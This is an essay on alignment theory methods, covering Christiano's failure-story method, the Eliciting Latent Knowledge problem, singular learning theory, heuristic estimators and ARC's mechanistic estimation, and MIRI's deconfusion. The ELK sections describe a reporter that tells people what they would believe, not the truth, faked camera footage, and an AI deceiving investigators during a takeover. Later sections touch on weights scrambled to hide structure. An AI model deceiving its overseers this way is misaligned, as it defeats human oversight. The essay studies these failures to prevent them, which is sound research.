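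Encryption shows how a story about an attack can lead to a definition. Suppose that anyone can encrypt a message to a general with a published key, only the general can decrypt it, and the same message always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is either "attack" or "wait" can encrypt both words and see which result matches. The eavesdropper has learned the message without decrypting anything, so it is too weak to define a secure system as one where nobody else can decrypt a message. Semantic security requires that anything an eavesdropper can feasibly work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could have worked out almost as well without the ciphertext. A system that always encrypts a message in the same way can't meet this definition, so the sender has to add randomness.

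Christiano sees two differences between his work and ordinary computer science. Computer scientists usually move quickly from telling stories to working with exact definitions, where they spend most of their time. They can also specify a hard case completely, for example by listing every connection in a network, whereas nobody can specify a whole world. He thinks the second difference is usually one of degree, because theorists rarely need to write out the whole network either.

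The precedent supports the claim that informal work can lead to good definitions. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people tend to forget fields that never got beyond stories. Wei Dai, another commenter, drew a gloomier lesson from cryptography, where attackers sometimes break systems that have security proofs.

### What counts as plausible

ARC admits on its website that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Deep learning suggests that this limitation could be serious. It is the most successful learning method we have, and it depends on the special structure of real data that Kosoy hopes to describe. A theorist who required a learning algorithm to work on every possible dataset would have rejected it.

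Christiano requires an algorithm to work only in plausible worlds, so he could dismiss a failure story that assumes arbitrary data. But dismissing a story requires knowing which feature of the real world it leaves out. If alignment is possible because of some structure that nobody has noticed, his method will keep rejecting algorithms that would have worked. He doubted that this would matter much. He had seen no alignment scheme that depended on a model being complicated, and he was sceptical that a technique that fails on simple kinds of reasoning would succeed on messy ones.

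The alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the method but asked how Christiano knows when a story is compelling enough that he should go back to looking for algorithms. Shah gave the example of iterated amplification. Around 2016, people were already asking how it could translate between two languages if everyone involved knew only one of them. A neural network can learn a language from large amounts of text, but there is no obvious way to divide that learning into pieces that those people could check. Shah thought the later story about off-screen computers was essentially the same objection, stated more clearly and generally, and asked what had changed.

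Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so his bar for plausibility is low. Amplification had probably never met his standard, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. At first he hoped amplification could carry out the learning process itself, inside an enormous tree of small tasks, and the open problem seemed to be how to keep that process aligned. He also didn't yet have a clear idea of what worst-case safety would require. In 2016 he moved into more applied work, and his views on the theory changed more slowly. By early 2018 he thought the approach needed more fundamental additions.

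His answer separates rejecting a particular version of an algorithm from deciding whether to repair or abandon the approach. One story is enough to break a version, and the translation story seems to have done that by 2016. The method has no rule for the second decision, which depends on a judgement about what an eventual solution will look like. Christiano said there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

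Shah's other objection was that he could break any proposal with the same story. In the story, the designers overlook some circumstance, and the AI learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails when the overlooked one arises. If this counts as plausible, no algorithm can pass.

Christiano replied that he starts from stories like that, then asks what the rule of thumb is and what about the new circumstance makes the AI kill people. He keeps adding details until they contradict each other or he becomes fairly sure that someone could fill in the rest. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he has to decide when he has seen enough, and he agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce those intuitions and would struggle to use the method himself, though he didn't think this made the method worse.

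This problem is more serious when accepting an algorithm than when rejecting one. Other people can examine a detailed failure story, and may come to agree with it even if they could never have invented it. But when nobody can think of a story, outsiders have to trust that the people who tried were imaginative enough. A newcomer who improves one of Kosoy's regret bounds doesn't need that kind of trust.

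Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a scale of five:

1. *Naive alignment*: we are satisfied once we can tell a story about how a scheme works.
2. *Typical-case alignment*: we try hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. *Worst-case alignment*: we try hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
4. *Ordinary paranoia*: we can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
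5. *Security mindset*: we also have an explicit argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter put Christiano at 3. Christiano replied that he doesn't see much difference between 3 and 4, since he would be happy for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible over time. He regarded 5 as a later stage of the same process, in which people who have long failed to find a failure story try to explain why there can't be one. Kosoy wants something close to 5, with a theorem as the argument. Christiano expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone reached 5.

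### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the method its largest public trial in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which turned the story about cameras into a problem other people could work on.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor computes what the camera would show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show the diamond after it is gone. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that this would happen. The ELK problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor has inferred.

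An obvious first attempt is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would pass that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

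| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the footage shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and the faked footage shows a diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter.

From there the work proceeds as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. In most of the counterexamples, the reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but its answers depend on what people would believe.

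For example, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. This reporter passes the training but misses tricks that depend on physics no human knows. The builder then gives the humans AI assistants to teach them the physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent may discover things more efficiently than any process people can follow, so teaching them everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that debate, amplification and imitative generalisation all fail to solve ELK, even if everything else about them works.

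The builder also tries to make the dishonest reporter harder to learn by having training favour simpler reporters. This might work because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker responds with a larger predictor. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, but the dictionary may have to translate from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to diamonds, which could make the direct translator more complex than the human simulator.

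Next, the builder observes that the predictor can compute that a diamond is gone before it computes everything the camera will show, and penalises reporters that wait for the later steps. The breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. When the tampering happens, the predictor can compute that people will think the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the diamond will be taken. A reporter that has learned to answer as soon as either the truth or people's belief has been computed will then say that the diamond is there.

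Both players treat the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't expect a real AI to be so tidy, but argues that an AI could reason this way about some things some of the time, and that it would be odd for a good training method to fail just because it did.

They also gave a partial answer to Shah's worry about judgement. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. They set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond one atom at a time over many years. They compared their informal steps to those of a mathematician who leaves out details, expecting that someone could fill them in, and they let either player ask for more detail. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited the public to play the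 builder, provided that each proposal handled every counterexample so far. Newcomers could therefore check their ideas against a list, even if they didn't share Christiano's intuitions.

In a footnote, the authors wrote that the method plays a role in their work similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. The comparison with experiment seems closer, since a counterexample can refute a proposal but surviving a series of them doesn't prove it safe. The game ended without a victory of either kind. None of the proposals worked in the worst case, but several had weakened the simplest counterexample, and the authors were no longer sure that the difficulty was fundamental rather than a collection of technical problems. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

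### Where the problem stands in 2026

Nearly five years later, ELK remains open. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, aims to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Other researchers have studied honesty through experiments. A November 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tested ways to elicit honesty and detect lies on a range of deliberately dishonest models. Experimenters who build a dishonest model know what it is hiding, but in the hardest cases of ELK no human knows the truth.

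ARC still rejects any algorithm for which it can see a plausible story of how it would eventually fail, and still refers readers to the 2021 report for its agenda. But day to day, its researchers now look for mathematical explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs, an approach that grew out of ARC's work on heuristic arguments. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave this programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He added in the comments that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

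If the programme succeeded, people could use an explanation of a model to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. Christiano expects the estimate to jump when an AI starts trying to take over, unless the AI could also deceive the investigators, as in the faked footage example. He suggested asking instead what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what people want but would still be far from fully reliable. Eventually, he wrote, theorists will have to do the philosophical work of defining questions about the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. In 2021, he and his co-authors had said that one attraction of ELK was that they didn't have to get stuck on philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge.

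## The case for estimates that physicists would accept

ARC's researchers now spend much of their time calculating what neural networks will output and comparing the results with the actual outputs. Physicists routinely work this way. They rarely have a proof that a calculation describes a real system, and they trust it on other grounds.

The ideal gas law is a familiar example of an estimate that people use without a proof about the motion of every molecule. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false. At 0°C and atmospheric pressure, it predicts that a mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules) fills 22.41 litres. Nitrogen fills 22.40 litres, and carbon dioxide, whose molecules attract each other more strongly, fills 22.26. Because the approximations are explicit, physicists know to expect larger errors in cold, dense gases that are about to condense. They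 can also check a limiting case. As a gas thins out, its molecules spend less time near each other, so its volume should approach the predicted one, and it does.

This standard could let theorists make claims about networks too complicated to prove theorems about. Unlike a failure story, such a claim comes with a number that can turn out to be wrong.

### Which solution will learning prefer?

Singular learning theory describes which parameter settings a network tends to learn when many of them fit the training data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators. Daniel Murfet, one of Sequent's founders, has worked on applying it to deep learning and alignment.

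The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability and revises the probabilities as data arrive. The *free energy* of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the region receives, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. For n training examples,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where the logarithms are natural and L is the average misfit to the data at the region's best settings. The number λ, called the *learning coefficient*, measures how fast the supply of nearly-best settings shrinks as we demand a closer fit. A low λ means that a great many settings are almost as good as the best one. The number m is usually 1, in which case the last term vanishes.

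When we fit a straight line to data, any move away from the best parameters makes the fit worse. Near them, the loss looks like a sum of squares, one for each parameter. With d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the standard statistical penalty of (d/2) log n. In a neural network, by contrast, we can often double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing anything the network does. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gave the example of a loss that has ten parameters but is a sum of only eight squares. Two parameters are free to vary, and λ is 4 instead of 5.

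A smaller example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has two parameters, both between −1 and 1, and its loss is w₁²w₂². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. With 10,000 examples, a setting is about as good as the best if its loss is below 1/10,000. About 5.6% of all settings pass this test. If the loss were w₁² + w₂², the passing settings would form a small disc and make up only 0.008%. For the cross, λ is ½ and m is 2, so the complexity penalty is

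½ log 10,000 − log log 10,000 ≈ 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4

The standard formula for two parameters gives 9.2. Exact integration gives 3.0 for the cross and 9.5 for the disc. These values differ from the formulas' results because both formulas leave out a part that stays bounded as n grows. Counting parameters would badly overestimate this model's complexity.

The formula also predicts that learning happens in jumps. Suppose a rough solution has λ = 4 and an exact one has λ = 5, but the rough solution's average loss is 0.01 higher. The rough solution has lower free energy while 0.01n is less than log n, which holds up to about 650 examples. After that the learner switches to the exact solution. Murfet calls such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water.

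Alignment theorists would like to make the same comparison between a network that is honest and one that is honest only when people can check. If both fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower λ should be favored. That could be a problem, since the honest network may not have the lower λ.

### Where the theorem stops

Watanabe proved the formula in the limit of large n, under several conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one source. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the learner's initial probabilities must not exclude the best settings. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, which rules out corners and breaks. The model must either match the source exactly or have a mismatch that satisfies a further technical condition. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.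 A ReLU has a corner at zero, so these networks don't meet the conditions as stated.

Developers also don't train networks in a Bayesian way. They use gradient descent, which keeps only one setting of the parameters at a time.

Murfet said on AXRP which parts of his case were proved. The formula holds as n grows, but terms that nobody has calculated could hide the predicted jumps at any realistic n. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that the jumps would appear even in toy systems, until he and his colleagues looked and found them. The step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification. Murfet treats it as a prediction one might make if the two processes are similar, and then tests it. In a language model with three million parameters, his group found that training divides into four or five stages that are mostly invisible in the overall loss. Preliminary results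 for GPT-2 Small, which is roughly fifty times larger, looked similar.

He said that nobody knew whether the same holds for very large models. Their loss falls smoothly, which seems to count against it. He guessed that a large model learns many things at once, so one part can be stuck on a difficult structure while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because a smooth curve no longer counts against it. To address this, his group freezes all of a network except one component and measures λ for that component alone.

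### Measuring λ

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. For others, researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained network, they draw nearby settings with probability proportional to exp(−(n/log n) × loss). They calculate how much higher the loss is at these settings, on average, than at the trained one, and multiply by n/log n. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, the estimate should be about 5, because each square contributes one half. Physicists will recognise the same rule for squared terms in the energy of a warm system.

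This procedure assumes that the trained network is close to a local minimum of the loss, that the sampler visits a representative selection of nearby settings without moving to another solution, and that n is large enough for the limiting formula to be accurate. The third assumption can fail even when the sampling is perfect. In the cross-shaped example, a perfect sampler would return about 0.39 instead of 0.5 when n is 10,000.

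Sampling is the main practical difficulty, and Murfet was at first extremely pessimistic about it. He doesn't believe anyone will ever sample accurately from the full distribution for a large network. His colleagues tried an approximate method anyway, which takes little compute. It follows the gradient and adds random noise, and it might work if λ depends only on coarse features of the distribution that are easy to detect.

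They could test this on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with nothing in between, because Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true values of λ for these networks. In 2024 Zach Furman and Edmund Lau reported fairly accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters, which surprised Murfet. He also warned that deep linear networks are simpler in important ways than the networks people use, and said of the estimates for language models, "We have basically no idea about that." He trusts a jump in the estimate as a sign that something has changed inside a model, but he doesn't trust the value itself. He doesn't see how anyone could check the values for large models without a fundamental advance in theory.

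Researchers have no independent way to check an estimate of λ in a language model, whereas chemists can check the gas law's prediction by weighing the gas. The estimates can still help researchers find stages in training, just as an uncalibrated thermometer can show when water starts to boil. But to predict whether training will favor an honest solution over a dishonest one, researchers would need to know which has the lower λ, and that depends on the values Murfet doesn't yet trust.

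### The presumption of independence

Singular learning theory starts from a theorem and relies on experiment where the theorem doesn't apply. ARC wants to know whether reasoning without proof could follow exact rules. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we should multiply them to estimate the probability of both. We keep that estimate until someone notices a connection.

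Suppose fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and we want the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds. Following every collision is hopeless, but if we treat the balls as independent, we can easily calculate how each one's likely position spreads out. Well before twenty seconds are up, each ball is equally likely to be on either side, so the answer is 50%. The only non-deductive step is assuming that the balls are independent. Running a simulation many times would give a similar number, but the calculation also gives a reason for it.

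Such an estimate can be wrong by chance or because of an overlooked connection, which the stated probability doesn't account for. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated, we conclude that there are infinitely many pairs of primes like 11 and 13, as most mathematicians believe. The same reasoning gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

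The rule is still useful. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 articles on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged for themselves what was convincing.

### Fermat's equation

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. We can guess this without a proof.

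Let a be the larger of a and b. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ then lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. There are a possible values of b, so a of the numbers in the range are sums of the right form. The number of nth powers in the range is also proportional to a. If the sums and the powers are unrelated, the expected number of matches is proportional to

a × a / aⁿ = 1/aⁿ⁻²

There are about N values of a between N and 2N, so the expected number of solutions near size N is proportional to N × 1/Nⁿ⁻², which is N³⁻ⁿ.

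| n | Expected solutions near size N | What mathematicians found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proportional to N, so very many | Very many, starting with 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | About the same small number however large N is, so infinitely many in total | None |
| 4 | Proportional to 1/N, so probably none at all | None |

For cubes, the calculation predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but a search finds none. If the estimate is right, the chance of finding none is about 5%, which casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. The estimate fails because it ignores how solutions are related. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a much more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 100% to zero.

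It would be natural to conclude that the method can't be trusted when it predicts a thin but endless supply of solutions. But it makes the same kind of prediction for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, and there it is right. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions. Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

The estimate itself doesn't tell us which of the two equations has a hidden structure. Somebody has to go and look.

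Christiano and colleagues used the case n = 4 to show how later arguments revise an estimate:

1. The first calculation gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists.
2. The smallest case that contributes to this figure is a = 6. Checking it by hand turns up no solution, and the estimate falls to 2.3%.
3. Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution, so we need to count only solutions without a common factor. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
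4. Both the sums and the fourth powers are more crowded near the bottom of the range, which makes a match likelier. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
5. A fourth power always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which makes a match likelier again. The estimate rises to 2.2%.

Checking more small cases soon brings the chance below 0.01%. One more observation could always overturn the conclusion, as it did for cubes, but nothing learned later can weaken a valid proof.

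### What an estimator should do

A proof checker such as Lean either accepts a proposed proof or gives no verdict. ARC wants a similar program for uncertain reasoning, which it calls a *heuristic estimator*. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess of the quantity. It needs the whole set because one argument may raise the estimate and another may lower it, whereas a single proof is enough to settle a question.

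Christiano and colleagues listed six properties such a program should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at zero or above.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Neither does repeating the arguments or putting them in a different order.
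- If it has no reason to think two quantities are related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

Simple estimators don't have all six properties, even though the properties sound undemanding. Suppose the program guesses halfway between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be unknown quantities that are each 0 or 1. The program guesses ½ for AB, and also for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so the guesses should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. ARC's best attempt in 2022 tracked correlations between quantities and sometimes produced probabilities below zero or above one. ARC knew of no estimator then that had all six properties.

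They deliberately left out a seventh property, that each valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we start by estimating that their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, so we raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has made our estimate worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to show us can therefore usually mislead us using only valid ones. This is a serious weakness for researchers who worry about deceptive machines. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed another requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimate is likely to be too low, it should already have raised it.

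### Everything happens for a reason

The presumption of independence is safe only if departures from it have causes that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

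In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned a version of this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. For a circuit that works on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do produce none, sometimes for an obvious reason, as with the circuit that flips every bit. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit that produces none, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

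ARC arrived at this version after finding flaws in two earlier ones, much as Christiano looks for cases where an algorithm fails. The first was about circuits that always output 1, and a checker could have passed it by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The conjecture therefore needs the remaining 1%, which lets the checker accept some explanations that, like heuristic arguments, are good evidence but not proof. In later work, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studied random networks as a standard of ordinary behaviour for recognising coincidences. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with a plausible extra assumption,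 a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. It still thinks somebody could find a checker that works. Such a checker would never count as finished if it needed a proof, but people could still test it on circuits and come to rely on it, which is enough by physicists' standards. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and may change direction.

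### Competing with random samples

Later in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more practical target. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that calculation from the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation no longer than the network's own description.

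Such estimates matter most for rare disasters. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each holds once in a million runs. If we know from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, which takes about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs. The explanation behind such a calculation need not mean anything to people, so it would have done little to satisfy Thurston, who thought the purpose of a proof was human understanding. ARC expects the explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible as the network.

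ARC calls the calculations it wants *mechanistic*, a word it hasn't managed to define. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer offers the rule of thumb that you should never assume behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. His example is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we try 100 numbers, and 60 of them score +1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator treats the untested numbers as averaging zero, so it divides the surplus of 20 by a billion and gives 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer. But if every number had scored +1 for some reason, this estimator would have kept giving almost zero until someone supplied the reason.

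The first substantial test came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, when it is untrained and its weights are random. The paper estimates the network's average output over random inputs without running the network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics called cumulants layer by layer. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method keeps cumulants up to some order K and drops the rest.

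They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method matches sampling's accuracy in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof applies when the functions between layers are polynomials. The experiments used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for those networks is experimental.

Wu and colleagues tested their method against true averages obtained from about 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to lose to sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order, although the theory predicts that they would win again at greater widths. The theory also predicts how fast the error shrinks as width grows. With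 K = 3, for example, doubling the width should divide the squared error by eight. For wide networks, the measured errors followed the predicted curves. Perhaps the most convincing check was to remove two refinements that are necessary according to the theory. The error then stopped shrinking with width, as predicted. A physicist would be pleased that the theory correctly predicted when the method would fail as well as when it would work.

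The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is nearly useless for events rarer than about one in 5,700, but the method was still within 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller. A big enough sample can confirm an estimate like one in 570,000, but none could confirm one in 10¹⁸, so anyone relying on that figure would be trusting the theory well beyond the range where people had tested it.

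The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms use less arithmetic than sampling but often take longer to run, because nobody has optimised them. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Networks that are not random

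ARC's result applies to networks with random weights, but the networks people deploy are trained. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still to come, would start with an empty explanation and add to it at every step of training. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them all will miss their effects. The estimate for cubes in Fermat's equation failed for a similar reason, although the structure it missed was an accident of arithmetic rather than a product of training.

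Winer acknowledges that ARC has no general way to describe the structures that training creates, and hasn't fully understood a single non-trivial example. He writes that continued failure to understand one will be "a huge red flag". He also thinks nobody at ARC can yet spell out how to detect when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, which was one of the original purposes of the work.

David Matolcsi, who spent a little more than a year at ARC, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. Nobody can explain every detail of a large model, so an algorithm that builds an explanation has to choose which details to use its limited computation on. One of his objections is that this choice is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but seems extremely hard, and nobody knows how to make it. ARC later adopted the goal of beating sampling, which at least gives a way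 to tell a better choice from a worse one but doesn't provide a method for choosing. Random networks don't raise the problem, since they have no special structure to choose among.

Another former member of ARC objected to the foundations. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, written after an internship of about three months, describes how its author came to think that logic and statistics were two different subjects. Examples such as the twin primes seemed to involve both only by accident, much as DNA interests both chemists and information theorists without any grand theory uniting their fields. A conversation with Scott Aaronson changed the author's mind. A circuit might have a surprising property because of a theorem that part of the circuit depends on, or because of a statistical fact about how its parts behave. A complete theory of why circuits have such properties would have to include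 both kinds of reason.

The author still expects the strongest versions of the no-coincidence principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof, so some reasons will stay out of reach, and cryptography can hide a reason from anyone without the key. Cryptography is the more worrying problem for alignment. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from watching what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying them would be hopeless. Winer proposes watching the whole of training and recording each structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires an ability to recognise structure, which ARC doesn't yet have.

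He also says that ARC is willing to learn about the world's data from samples, for example to measure how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It won't study the model this way, because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. Nothing has optimised a gas like that, so agreement with measurement is weaker evidence about a trained network than about a gas, unless the calculation follows from the network's mechanism.

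Christiano's *Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. He thinks this second bet is less likely than not to be right. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

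## The case for removing confusion before proving anything

ARC's programme depends on the word "mechanistic", which its researchers can't yet define. For years MIRI treated undefined concepts like this as the main problem in alignment. Its researchers thought nobody understood words like "agent", "goal" and "optimise" well enough to know which theorems were worth proving.

### What Cantor did for infinity

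Nate Soares called the remedy *deconfusion* in MIRI's 2018 research update, which he wrote with colleagues. Someone who has deconfused a topic can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, when subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

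Georg Cantor cleared this up in the nineteenth century by defining two collections as the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we write eight new items in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new items take the first eight places, 1 takes the ninth, 2 takes the tenth, and so on. Each item is paired with the number of its place, so the longer list is the same size as the original. This is what "8 plus infinity is infinity" means. But "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. If we remove the even numbers from the original list, infinitely many numbers remain, but if we remove every number above eight, only eight remain. We therefore can't subtract infinity from both sides of the equation, which resolves the paradox.

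By twenty, Soares had learned these ideas and could think clearly about infinity, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor. He concluded from this that one person can pass deconfusion on to another.

Soares gives two other cases from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in a few equations. Archimedes reached results in both branches of calculus about two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a simple formal method. Soares thinks both fields began to grow quickly only after someone made the intuitions exact enough for many researchers to share.

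These cases support working on concepts first, but they don't show that a field can stop there, since Cantor and Maxwell both ended with mathematics. Faraday could also learn from experiments with magnets and wires when his intuition was wrong, a check that most of MIRI's researchers didn't have.

### Half the battle

Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet do this for alignment. When he tried to explain what he meant by "optimisation" or by "aiming" a powerful system at a task, he had to be careful not to talk nonsense, which he took as a sign that he was still confused.

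For example, the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board. Intuitively, they wouldn't try to take over the world however much computing power they had. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't mean having the right physics, because ancient people reasoned about the real world without it. Perhaps the system has to contain a small representation of all of reality. But then why does a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits count as one, when a chessboard doesn't? Soares suspected that even these questions were confused.

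A theorist could skip this stage, choose a convenient definition of "reasons about the real world", and prove that systems outside it are safe. Even if the proof were flawless, a definition that drew the boundary in the wrong place would lead people to apply the theorem to a dangerous system.

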